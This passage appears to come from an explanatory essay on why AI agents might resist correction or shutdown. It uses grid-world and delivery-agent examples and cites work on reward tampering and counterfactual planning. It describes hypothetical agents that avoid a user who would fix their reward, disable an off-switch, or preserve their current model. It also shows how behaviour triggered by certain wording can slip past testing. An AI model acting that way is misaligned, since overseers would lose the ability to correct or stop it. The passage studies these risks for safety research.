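Omohundro also predicted that AI systems would protect their goals from change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this too depends on what the agent plans for. In its example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly counts rocks, but a user will correct it to count diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always have its current reward function has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. The second agent may contradict itself by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. The delivery agent is similarly inconsistent when it pays to reinstate an order and then pays to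 cancel it, but here the inconsistency lets people correct a mistake.

Whether an agent has reason to gather resources also depends partly on what its model covers. If the delivery agent's model covers one order and ends when the pump arrives, saving money for next year has no value in that model. If the model includes later orders, money saved today can lead to later rewards. But even a narrow task can reward gathering large amounts of some resource. For example, a model that covers only the search for a proof might include getting extra computers, because they would make success more likely.

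### When something else selects the model

Now suppose the agent in the grid has both models, and something else selects which one it uses each day. If the selection depends on the wording of the request, the agent might disable the switch when someone mentions interruptions and leave it alone otherwise. An observer who knows both models but not how the selection works can predict only that the agent will either disable the switch or leave it alone.

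An agent that rarely uses the larger model may still disable the switch. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of using that model each day, independent of earlier days, and the switch stays disabled once the agent disables it. The probability that the agent has disabled the switch within 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Leaving the switch out of one model therefore gives little protection against an act that can't be undone if the agent occasionally uses another model that includes the switch.

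Whether the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how the selection came about. A fixed rule written by a programmer gives it no new reason to do so. But suppose training adjusts the selection to increase reward. The agent earns an average of 37 on days when it uses the larger model and 21.5 on days when it uses the smaller one, so training will favor the larger one. A path now leads from the selection, through the route and the switch, to the reward. The incentive to avoid shutdown has returned, even though the agent still has the smaller model and is coherent when using it.

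An agent might also think about which model it will use tomorrow, which gives it a reason to keep the one it is using now. With the larger model, it expects to lose 37 − 21.5 = 15.5 if it switches to the smaller one. With the smaller model, it expects to lose 43 − 37 = 6 on the longer walk it would take after switching, for no benefit. Which model it would settle on may therefore depend on which it was using when it first considered the question. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar result about an agent whose rewards depend on its own beliefs: if it plans for changes to the model that produces those beliefs, it may have a reason to preserve the current one. An agent that doesn't foresee such changes has no reason to interfere with them.

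The pressure toward agreement therefore affects the agent's drives as well as its losses. If the agent makes its models agree by adopting their common refinement, the resulting single model will include the switch if any of the earlier models did.

### Whether limited models are safer

Some researchers hope to use limited models as a safety measure. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could "blind" agents to some features of their environment to make them easier to control. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, develops this into a general method for hypothetical machines as capable as people. The system learns a model of the real world and uses it to build a second, deliberately different model. It finds the action that would maximize expected utility in the second model's world and performs that action in the real one. Holtman uses the method to design an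 emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can correct the agent's goals. Such an agent has two conflicting models, but its designers know that it chooses actions using only the second.

Limits on what a model covers may also limit ambition. Ngo mentions a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to rely on AI services that work within limits on time and resources. A system with separate models for ordering pumps, scheduling repairs and paying invoices might do each task very well without any plan that covers all three. If its models had conflicting aims, it would also waste effort that a more unified system could put into a single aim.

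The argument against relying on this is that an agent can do a great deal of damage with one narrow model. Suppose the delivery agent must get a pump to a factory by Friday and has plenty of money. It might book every van in the district to be sure of having one. If a hospital needs a van that day to collect blood, the agent has no reason to leave one free, because its model covers only arrival times. Even if the agent is wildly inconsistent about everything else, that doesn't help the hospital. Holtman describes the general worry that a very powerful system with a slightly incomplete goal may achieve it perfectly and cause serious harm as a side effect.

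An agent also has no reason to protect something that its model leaves out. The agent that ignores the off-switch won't try to disable it, but it won't step around the switch's cable either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes a similar trade-off for agents that ignore changes to their reward functions. These agents don't resist correction by the user, but they also don't protect the reward function from accidents.

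Changing models also makes an agent harder to predict. In an example from the same paper, an agent's reward depends on a pair of numbers that represent its beliefs. One predictive model represents "90 percent sure of the first state" as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and its reward function isn't updated to match, the function will reward the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed.

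Good behavior under one model is therefore weak evidence of good behavior under another. Suppose testers give the grid agent 1,000 ordinary requests and it never disables the switch. If later requests are like these and the trials are independent, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the agent will disable the switch less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if the agent uses its larger model only when a request mentions interruptions, and none of the 1,000 did, the testers can't apply that figure to requests that do.
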